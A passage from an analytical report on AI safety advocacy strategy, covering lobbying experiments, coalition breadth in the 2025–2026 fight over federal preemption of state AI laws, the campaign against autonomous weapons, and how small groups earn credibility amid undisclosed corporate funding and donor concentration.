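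Both groups would get the same email asking them to sign the statement, but only the early group would also be offered a meeting. After three months, before offering meetings to the later group, the advocates would compare how many of the 300 legislators in each group had signed. They would have to include those who declined the meeting, because people who accept are likely to be more sympathetic already. If 10 per cent of the later group had signed, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 8 percentage points. If only half of the early group accepted a meeting, the meetings would have to raise signing among those who attended by about 16 points to produce that effect.

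A small group of advocates could do this work. At the pace of ControlAI's one employee in Canada, two people could probably hold the early group's 150 meetings in less than a year, but the comparison period would then have to be longer than three months. The advocates should publish their plan beforehand and report the result even if the briefings make no difference.

The group should also ask for something harder than signing, such as cosponsoring a particular bill, and record any vote on that bill before the later briefings begin. If signatures rose but cosponsorship and votes did not, the group would have good reason to spend less time collecting signatures.

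## Should a coalition stay narrow or grow broad?

The experiments on lobbying mostly tested one messenger at a time, but AI safety groups usually work with others and have to decide how many partners to accept. A broad coalition reaches more legislators, because a senator who ignores a frontier-risk group may listen to a teachers' union or a network of churches. A position also looks politically safer when groups that normally disagree both hold it. But every partner has to accept the demand, so it tends to get vaguer as more partners join. Negotiating a joint letter also takes staff time that could go to drafting a bill.

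The size of a coalition's membership need not match the breadth of its demand. For example, a thousand organisations can ask for one short rule.

### What studies of lobbying coalitions found

Breadth seems to help most when an issue already attracts a lot of lobbying. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Junk called a coalition diverse if it united different kinds of interests, such as business associations and non-profits, and successful if it attained its policy preferences. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful on heavily lobbied issues, while more uniform coalitions did better on issues with less lobbying.

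Junk argues that on a crowded issue, policymakers worry about the repercussions of a decision that lacks wide support, and coalition members have more reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, partners with different interests still have to negotiate and risk their reputations, but policymakers care less about how many interests the coalition represents.

AI was a crowded issue in Washington by 2026, which would favour broad coalitions there, although one definition in a state bill may still be a quiet issue. But Junk's results don't transfer neatly to AI safety groups. Coalitions that backed a likely winner score well on preference attainment, and popular positions attract unlike partners more easily. Junk also measured diversity by type of interest, not by party, so the support for Illinois's audit law from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project may be closer to what Junk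 studied than an alliance of left-wing and right-wing campaigners.

In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), the political scientist Robin Phinney studied how advocates for poor Americans lobbied in the years before the federal welfare reform of 1996. These groups had few resources, and they compensated by working with diverse partners, which let them pool different kinds of resources and send information to policymakers. The reform still ended poor families' entitlement to federal cash aid, so whatever influence the advocates had was probably over its details.

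A coalition needs more than a long list of members to succeed. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, Maraam Dwidar spent seven years studying 1,700 social-justice coalitions in American politics and concluded that only certain kinds systematically succeed. Their members have different backgrounds and specialities, and their structure helps members learn from each other and adapt. In *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld argue that groups may also contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they take its breadth as a sign that it will win.

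### The fight over federal preemption

Broad AI coalitions have their best record in the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. Technology companies want a single national rulebook. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Consumer, labour, child-safety and frontier-risk groups have all opposed losing state laws without a strong federal law to replace them.

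| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband money | Colorado weakened its AI law before a court ruled |
| June 2026 | Draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
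| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Democratic sponsor began rewriting it in November |

Encode AI calls its role in defeating the moratorium "instrumental". In a month and a half it led five open letters representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. But Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so even if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, its opponents needed four Republican votes. The seventeen Republican governors who objected were probably better placed to win those votes than any list of non-profits. The final margin also overstates how many senators anyone persuaded, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

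Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the moratorium, did not remain an ally. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in March 2026 she led a bill that would also override state laws. The bill included protections for children, artists' work and conservative speech. She seems to have objected less to preemption than to getting nothing in return for it.

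Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Their attempt to put preemption in the defence bill also failed, but on 11 December President Trump issued an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress. The order set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI rules and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose rules the administration considered too burdensome. Alan Butler, who runs the digital-rights group EPIC, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that the president could not block state laws by executive order alone.

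The order may still have had some effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Polis had voiced reservations about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened its end. Either way, the coalition's ability to win votes in Congress was not enough to protect Colorado's law.

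### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered frontier-risk groups much of what they wanted. The draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). No state frontier-model law went that far at the time. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

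Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a letter against the draft bill, signed by more than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* quotes Demand Progress's policy adviser, who warned that the bill would remove the only legal safeguards against chatbots that flirt with children and pornographic deepfakes. This overstated the danger. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) explains that the bill left states free to regulate how companies deploy AI and to enforce their laws on child sexual abuse material and consumer privacy. The organisers may have chosen these examples because most of the signatories had little interest in how developers train models.

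In a separate letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states made the more careful argument that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court to attack state laws it was not meant to cover. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission also objected and refused to treat the draft as a basis for talks.

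The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, adopted the draft's safety rules with a narrower preemption clause. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, while preserving state protections for minors. The protests may have led to the narrower clause, but it did little for frontier-risk groups, since those three duties are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

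The larger concession came on 19 November, when Trahan proposed turning the clause into a federal floor, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Twenty advocacy groups had asked the Senate for a floor two months earlier, but the election better explains the timing. Trahan had needed Republican votes to pass anything in the old House, but Democrats had just won at least 259 seats in the new one. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The groups had made sure that Democrats had a position ready to adopt once they had the votes.

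### Why breadth helps more with blocking than enacting

Opponents of a bill can each reject it for a different reason, but supporters have to agree on a text. Suppose each group in a coalition has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a given draft, and the groups decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is:

20 groups: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

130 groups: 0.95¹³⁰ ≈ 0.001

In practice, groups influence each other, and organisers revise a draft until most of them can sign it. But the easiest way to revise it is to delete whatever somebody objects to, so a broad coalition can end up with a weak demand.

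The preemption coalition already shows signs of this difficulty. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier-model bill failed, signed the state lawmakers' letter. At a December debate, he said states should keep their authority over child safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler, on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia and Butler could both oppose a freeze, but they would have trouble writing a federal law together.

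The preemption coalition's victories are weak evidence that breadth helps, because almost everyone finds it easier to block a policy change than to win one. Baumgartner and colleagues found that even poorly funded groups usually succeed when they defend existing policy. However, defenders usually lost when the president's administration opposed them, and the preemption coalition won despite such opposition.

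The groups will need more than a blocking coalition in 2027. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so a bill that needs 60 votes will require at least four Republicans, as well as Trump's signature. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* recommends diverse coalitions when government is divided. Such coalitions may be getting harder to recruit. The political scientist Jesse Crosson finds that American interest groups increasingly line up behind one party and take positions outside their expertise to support it, according to Grossmann's *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (2025).

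### Left–right alliances in 2026

Several AI campaigns have worked across party lines. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the Pro-Human declaration, whose signatories included former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Dawn reports that the declaration contains 34 principles under five themes. A few are specific, such as a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. But the signatories did not have to agree on which principles mattered most or what they would concede to get them.

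Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, made a much narrower demand in May. It asked Trump for an executive order requiring companies to safety-test frontier models before release, as The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports. Bannon and dozens of pastors and regional activists signed. These signatories may be able to reach Republicans who would not meet Encode or EPIC, but Trump still opposed robust regulation in November.

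The Alliance for a Better Future is broad within one party. Fox News reports that its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and that it planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 promoting the concerns of parents and workers. It introduced itself with a video of parents testifying to Congress about chatbots that had harmed their children. Campaigning on chatbots extends conservative family groups' earlier work on online child safety, so they can take part without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

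On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about a federal AI law. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published, is a good test of what a broad coalition can agree on. Its signatories included frontier-risk groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, consumer and democracy groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They agreed on three minimum demands:

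- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should examine the models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should be a floor that states can exceed.

The signatories did not specify a computing threshold, a penalty or an agency to enforce the rules, and did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. They called whistleblower protections and child chatbot rules important but left both out of their minimum demands. They agreed on who should make the rules without having to agree on most of what the rules would be. Senators can still use the demands to judge a bill, since one that relies on companies' own safety frameworks would fail the first demand.

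The coalition was less politically balanced than the Pro-Human declaration. The Institute for Family Studies is an unusual link, because its people also signed the Humans First letter and sit on the Alliance for a Better Future's policy council. A few such organisations could help more in finding four Republican senators than another hundred progressive signatures would.

### What weapons campaigns show about narrow demands

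International campaigns against particular weapons have combined narrow demands with very large memberships. Small groups often start these campaigns, but the campaigns need help from leading organisations to grow. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* describes political scientist Charli Carpenter's research on why some causes attract global attention and others don't, with the campaign against "killer robots" as one case. In humanitarian arms control, the leading organisations are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Carpenter found that governments began making rules on small arms after these organisations took up the issue, but not on depleted uranium, which the organisations neglected.

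*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes a similar pattern for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Academics formed a committee on the subject in 2009, but the issue made political progress only after Human Rights Watch adopted it and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. Leading organisations may choose causes that already have good prospects, so their support may not have caused that progress. Still, a small group can reasonably spend some time trying to recruit one.

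The campaign then followed the model of earlier bans on landmines and blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer compare the three cases and argue that the model fits autonomous weapons badly.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs, often shown in photographs of civilians | No characteristic injury |
| What a ban would cover | A recognisable weapon | A recognisable weapon | A function that many weapons could have |
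| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None by 2020 |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Two-thirds majority if needed | Consensus |
| Outcome | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | Talks continue |

More than a thousand organisations joined the landmine campaign, but they could all explain its demand in a few words. "Ban killer robots" is just as short, but it is less clear what it covers, because a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may look identical, and a weapon may be autonomous only some of the time. The name also makes the problem sound like science fiction. Campaigners argued that such weapons could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, but better technology might eventually solve that problem.

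Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They should ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. And they should try to get the UN weapons convention to decide by majority vote. The comparison covers only three cases, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that it can't show which parts of a strategy matter most.

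### Stop Killer Robots in 2026

The campaign has since gained many more government supporters. In 2020, 30 members of the UN weapons convention backed its call for a ban. By September 2026, 70 members wanted to start negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That is more than half of the convention's members. The two figures measure slightly different commitments.

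The campaign has had less success with the text that government experts finished that month after three years of work. Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening it. The text still affirms the need for human control, as Rosert and Sauer had recommended, but the experts removed its reference to ethical considerations, the basis of the dignity argument. They also cut references to the weapons' design and to whether their behaviour is predictable.

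The convention's members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and members settled for two more years of work on a possible instrument. The campaign called this a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A treaty is still possible because the experts may recommend binding rules, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

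Supporters have a way round the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots points out in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and that a negotiating conference must follow if 65 members agree. Seventy members already favour negotiations, so there may be enough votes, although some of them might not want to hold talks over the objections of Russia and the United States.

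Landmine campaigners left the convention after one failed conference, but opponents of autonomous weapons have stayed for more than ten years. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* attributes this partly to disruption from the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaving the convention would mean accepting a treaty without the main military powers. China, India and Russia stayed out of the landmine treaty, but Rosert and Sauer still credit it with almost ending the use and trade of landmines. However, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn from the treaty because they fear Russia.

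Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, like those against autonomous weapons, have trouble defining what they want to ban, and they have no victims to show the public. The autonomous weapons campaign suggests that they could win over most governments and still make little progress if the countries that build the technology can block a decision.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

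Digital-rights groups have sometimes had another reason to avoid frontier-risk groups: they fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the opposite view, that concern about one AI risk usually adds to concern about the others. Which view is right determines whether the members of a broad coalition have to divide a fixed amount of attention or can help one another's campaigns.

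The best experimental evidence is against critics who say that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and people rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

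One contrary result came from the second of the three experiments, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

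A more important limit of the experiments is that participants, who came from an online panel, could rate several risks highly. Legislators have limited hearings and donors have limited money, so extinction campaigns could crowd out other work even if the public worries about everything at once. To test that, researchers would need to track hearings, grants and bills over time.

Frontier-risk groups may have a different problem, because talk of extinction doesn't get many people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such talk has not produced lasting public mobilisation and that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, the marketing group, so they have a professional interest in the choice of message.

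The September letter to the Senate offers some evidence for each side. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed it although it says AI poses "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", so at least some groups known for other causes no longer regard such language as a distraction. But the letter's minimum demands left out child chatbot rules, even though Common Sense Media also signed. Common Sense Media may have conceded this easily because Governor Newsom had signed California's chatbot law six days earlier.

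## What makes a small group credible?

The twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 all wanted something from the senators. Officials and journalists know that advocates have an interest in persuading them, and they seldom have time to check technical claims. A small group has no famous name to rely on, so it has to earn their trust in a way that a less honest group could not easily copy.

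### Why anyone should believe an advocate

The Global Journal's *Why Do We Trust NGOs?* (2012) reviews *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs: When Virtue Is Not Enough*, edited by Peter Gourevitch, David Lake and Janice Gross Stein. The book covers organisations that monitor elections and certify products as fair trade or free of child labour. Shoppers cannot tell from a product whether the farmer got a fair price, so they have to trust the label. Outsiders also cannot see an organisation's good intentions. People who share its values may take its word, but others will want claims they can check, or evidence that the organisation has given something up for its position and would suffer if it lied.

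Suppose a group tells a legislator that a chatbot gave its testers instructions for self-harm, and the legislator thinks that about half of such claims are sound. If the legislator believes the group, it gains donations and meetings worth $50,000. It can also publish every prompt and reply, which takes $10,000 of staff time and lets the company and reporters rerun the test. Critics have a 5 per cent chance of discrediting a sound claim and a 60 per cent chance of discrediting a false one. A discredited group loses $200,000 in donations and access. Its expected gain from publishing is:

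sound claim: 50,000 − 10,000 − 0.05 × 200,000 = $30,000

false claim: 50,000 − 10,000 − 0.60 × 200,000 = −$80,000

If a group has enough reputation to lose, it gains by publishing only when its claim is sound, so a legislator who sees the full record can be much more confident than before. The risk of exposure separates honest groups from dishonest ones, since both would pay the $10,000 cost. A new group with only $30,000 to lose would expect to gain $22,000 by publishing a false claim, so its transcripts would prove little until somebody had rerun the test. With these numbers, a group's reputation must be worth about $67,000 before lying becomes unprofitable. New groups can partly make up for having less to lose by asking a respected outsider to check their work before they publish.

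People also tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest. The 2023 extinction statement gains credibility this way, because the company heads who signed it seem to have every reason to call their products safe. Critics reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, and may lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The executives' signatures therefore add credibility only for readers who think the warning hurts their companies.

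An advocacy group can become more credible by admitting what its bill would not do. One anonymous senator discounts groups that leave out a major objection. Scott Wisor made this kind of admission when he said that a company could pass an audit under the Illinois law he had helped shape and still release a risky model.

### Which groups get into the newspapers

In *Making the News*, Andrews and Caren (2010) studied which organisations newspapers write about. They surveyed a random sample of 187 environmental groups in North Carolina, whose median staff was one person. They then collected all 2,095 news stories, editorials and opinion articles that mentioned those groups in 11 daily newspapers in 2004 and 2005. Most earlier studies had started with well-known organisations and so missed the groups that reporters ignored. In this sample, 41 per cent of the groups got no coverage.

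The researchers gave more weight to prominent articles and compared groups while holding their other characteristics constant. The ratios below are calculated from their estimates.

| Characteristic | Coverage compared with an otherwise similar group |
|---|---|
| 400 to 3,199 members, compared with fewer than 30 | 9.6 times as much |
| No individual members, compared with fewer than 30 | 5 times |
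| Took part in a demonstration in the past year | 2.7 times |
| 20 staff, compared with 10 | about 1.6 times |
| One point higher on a five-point scale of confrontational strategy | 0.6 times |

Groups with a few professional staff and no members got more coverage than tiny membership groups, and Andrews and Caren suspect this is due to their expertise. That is fairly encouraging for AI safety groups, many of which have the same structure, although the membership ratios are very imprecise. Issuing press releases and knowing reporters were also associated with more coverage, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for staff, membership and tactics.

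Demonstrations were associated with more coverage, and confrontation with less. The researchers measured confrontation by asking whether a group relied on lawsuits, boycotts and disruption, and whether it cared about appearing moderate. Many demonstrations, by contrast, are orderly and planned with the authorities. This pattern would favour PauseAI's lawful marches over Stop AI's blockades. But Stop AI's most dramatic moment, when Sam Altman was served a subpoena on stage, did get wide coverage, so one striking event can attract reporters even if a confrontational strategy usually doesn't.

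Local papers also preferred local subjects. Only 1.9 per cent of the articles mentioned global warming, while groups that worked on farming and urban sprawl tended to get more attention. Kenneth Andrews told Jessica Ruvinsky of the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that new groups should find out where reporters already go, such as city council meetings, and make their own agenda relevant there. An AI group might find reporters at a hearing on a data centre.

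These results are twenty years old and concern a well-established movement in one state. They also measure only attention. Andrews and Caren distinguish attention from standing, since a newspaper can mention a group only to mock it.

### What AI groups offer reporters

Product tests give reporters a number and a quotable example. In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm announced that 41 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, and that the figure rose to 82 per cent when testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the chatbot also wrote a goodbye letter for a supposed 13-year-old and almost never alerted parents to a crisis.

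Other people can repeat such a test if they have the prompts, which makes it more credible than a general warning. But the campaigners chose the prompts, as in the earlier Character.AI test, so 41 per cent is not the rate ordinary children would see. Newsroom America names the group as its source and includes no response from OpenAI, so the article added little independent checking. The group says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. That case may bring more checking, because the company's lawyers will have a strong incentive to find mistakes.

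Former employees can make a small group more credible because they can describe what outsiders cannot see. In 2025, Fortune covered an appeal by former OpenAI staff to California's attorney general over the company's attempt to escape its non-profit's control. California non-profits and unions had made their own appeal two weeks earlier, but they could not describe the company from the inside. Some former employees have risked money to stay free to speak. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he thought he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive. Other former employees may hold shares in a rival or have a grievance.

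Bereaved parents also speak from direct experience, and reporters seldom suspect them of seeking attention. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) mentions the Raines' lawsuit directly after a Common Sense Media survey figure, so the family's case illustrates the statistic. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC. Families who sue have a financial interest in the outcome, but they also have to produce chat records that the company can compare with its own. These records can establish what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it.

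### How a commissioned poll can mislead

Polls are the easiest evidence to buy. When the Alliance for a Better Future launched in March 2026, it released a poll by OnMessage Public Strategies, a Republican firm. In that poll, 83 per cent of voters were concerned about the development of AI and 81 per cent supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

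Both figures are plausible, since independent polls also find large majorities worried about AI. But "concerned" can include people who are only slightly worried, and a guardrail that protects children sounds as if it has no drawbacks. The 81 per cent might fall if the question mentioned one, such as age checks for adults. A senator also can't use that figure to choose between two bills that both claim to protect children.

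Even a neutral-sounding verb can change the answer to a survey question. In an American comparison that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 54 per cent of people said the government should "forbid" speeches against democracy, but 75 per cent said it should not "allow" them, which means the same in practice. A group that wants to ban superintelligence would therefore probably get a better result by asking whether the government should allow companies to build it.

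Groups can also mislead by choosing what to publish. A group may commission a poll with thirty questions and release only the five most helpful answers. Reporters can guard against this by asking for the full questionnaire, the order of the questions and the name of whoever paid for the poll. A group that publishes all of these without being asked takes the kind of risk that makes a claim credible.

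### The child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded

The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition relied on other organisations' credibility instead of earning its own. The San Francisco Standard revealed OpenAI's role in the coalition on 1 April 2026. Other outlets' accounts mostly repeat the Standard's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) is the fullest of these accounts, but Zukas writes for a company that sells VPNs. VPN companies have their own reason to dislike age-verification laws, because customers use VPNs to avoid age checks.

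Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political action committee on 8 January, the day before OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced their joint ballot measure. OpenAI would commit at least $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. That is about four times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2024. The Standard described the coalition as entirely funded by OpenAI.

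In February, the coalition emailed child-safety groups to ask for their support. The emails called the measure "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. The description was partly true, since Common Sense Media (2026) had announced itself as the measure's author, but it left out OpenAI, which was paying for the campaign and would be regulated by the measure.

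After the ballot effort stalled, the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of principles, such as age verification and limits on advertising to children. By March, Zukas reports, the small print was also gone, and neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. The emails also named state legislators' offices as collaborators, but the legislators told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

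The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with fourteen member organisations. Two, which the reports do not name, resigned after learning about OpenAI's involvement, and a third first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* recounts that an unnamed non-profit leader told the Standard the discovery was "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out about OpenAI's involvement before joining and declined. In Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, he objects to OpenAI writing "their own rules for how they interact with children".

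OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. An OpenAI executive and coalition members did tell the Standard that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on children's safety with AI, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. Their statement defends the policy but doesn't explain the emails. OpenAI could fairly have added that it had announced its support for the ballot measure in January, so anyone who searched for the measure's name would have found the connection. The groups that felt deceived had assumed that an email from a child-safety coalition would mention that connection.

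Critics also pointed out that Sam Altman chairs World, which sells identity and age verification and could gain customers from age-verification laws. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* notes there is no evidence of wrongdoing. The omission of OpenAI's name is a stronger complaint because it doesn't depend on guessing at motives. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, looked at the website and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing", a corporate campaign disguised as a grassroots one.

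A legislator who saw fourteen names would have assumed that all fourteen organisations had made an informed judgement, when at least three had not known whose campaign they were joining. The exposure doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much in Sacramento. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company as taking part in negotiations over the law that Newsom signed that September. Officials may keep meeting a large company they distrust because they need its cooperation, but they don't need the cooperation of a ten-person group.

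### Whether safety groups depend on too few donors

Critics make a similar charge against AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the field's largest charitable funder, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Center for AI Safety about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which makes grants to other groups, got most of its wealth from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

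Some of these donors have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Anthropic also pays for much of Public First's work, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If some of that money reaches safety groups, the groups' budgets will depend partly on the share price of a company they want governments to regulate. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

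In 2023, Politico examined another channel of influence, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon used Open Philanthropy's money to pay the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on distant catastrophes and adopting licensing rules that favour large developers. Horizon answered that donors do not choose the fellows and that host offices direct their work. Politico later reported that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had also helped fund AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

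Safety groups can point to positions their alleged patrons would not have chosen. Encode and the Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it. ControlAI wants to outlaw superintelligence, which would end the work of every leading AI company, including Anthropic. These examples are good evidence that Anthropic does not dictate the groups' demands.

They are weaker evidence against a subtler form of influence, in which a donor never gives an order but still decides which groups survive. The Center for AI Policy closed when its funding ran out, and nobody can say what it would have achieved with different donors. If one foundation pays for ten groups because it already agrees with them, each may be sincere, but their signatures on a letter are less informative than those of ten groups with separate donors.

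The charge differs from the one against OpenAI's coalition because Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, so a reporter can look up many of these relationships in minutes. But the database doesn't cover every donor, and a safety group that doesn't name its own donors has little standing to complain about a company's small-print disclosures.

### What disclosure does to trust

Groups may hesitate to name their funders because disclosure can reduce their influence. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler tested this with American political advertisements in 2015. Attacks from unknown groups persuaded people more than attacks from candidates did, but telling people who funded a group removed that advantage.

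Concealment may also harm groups that had no part in it. In Edward Walker and Andrew Le's survey experiments (*Poisoning the Well*, 2023), people who learned that a company had secretly backed an advocacy group lost trust in advocacy groups more generally. If AI campaigns work the same way, OpenAI's coalition may have made legislators a little more suspicious of honest child-safety groups.

Neither study was about AI or tested officials, who deal with the same groups repeatedly and can punish them by refusing further meetings. A small group is probably safer disclosing its funding early. It may lose some support immediately, but opponents cannot later claim to have uncovered the funding.

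### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has demanded to know who supports its critics. In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its move to a for-profit structure, it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home in August while he was having dinner with his wife. The subpoena was for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, wrote that OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

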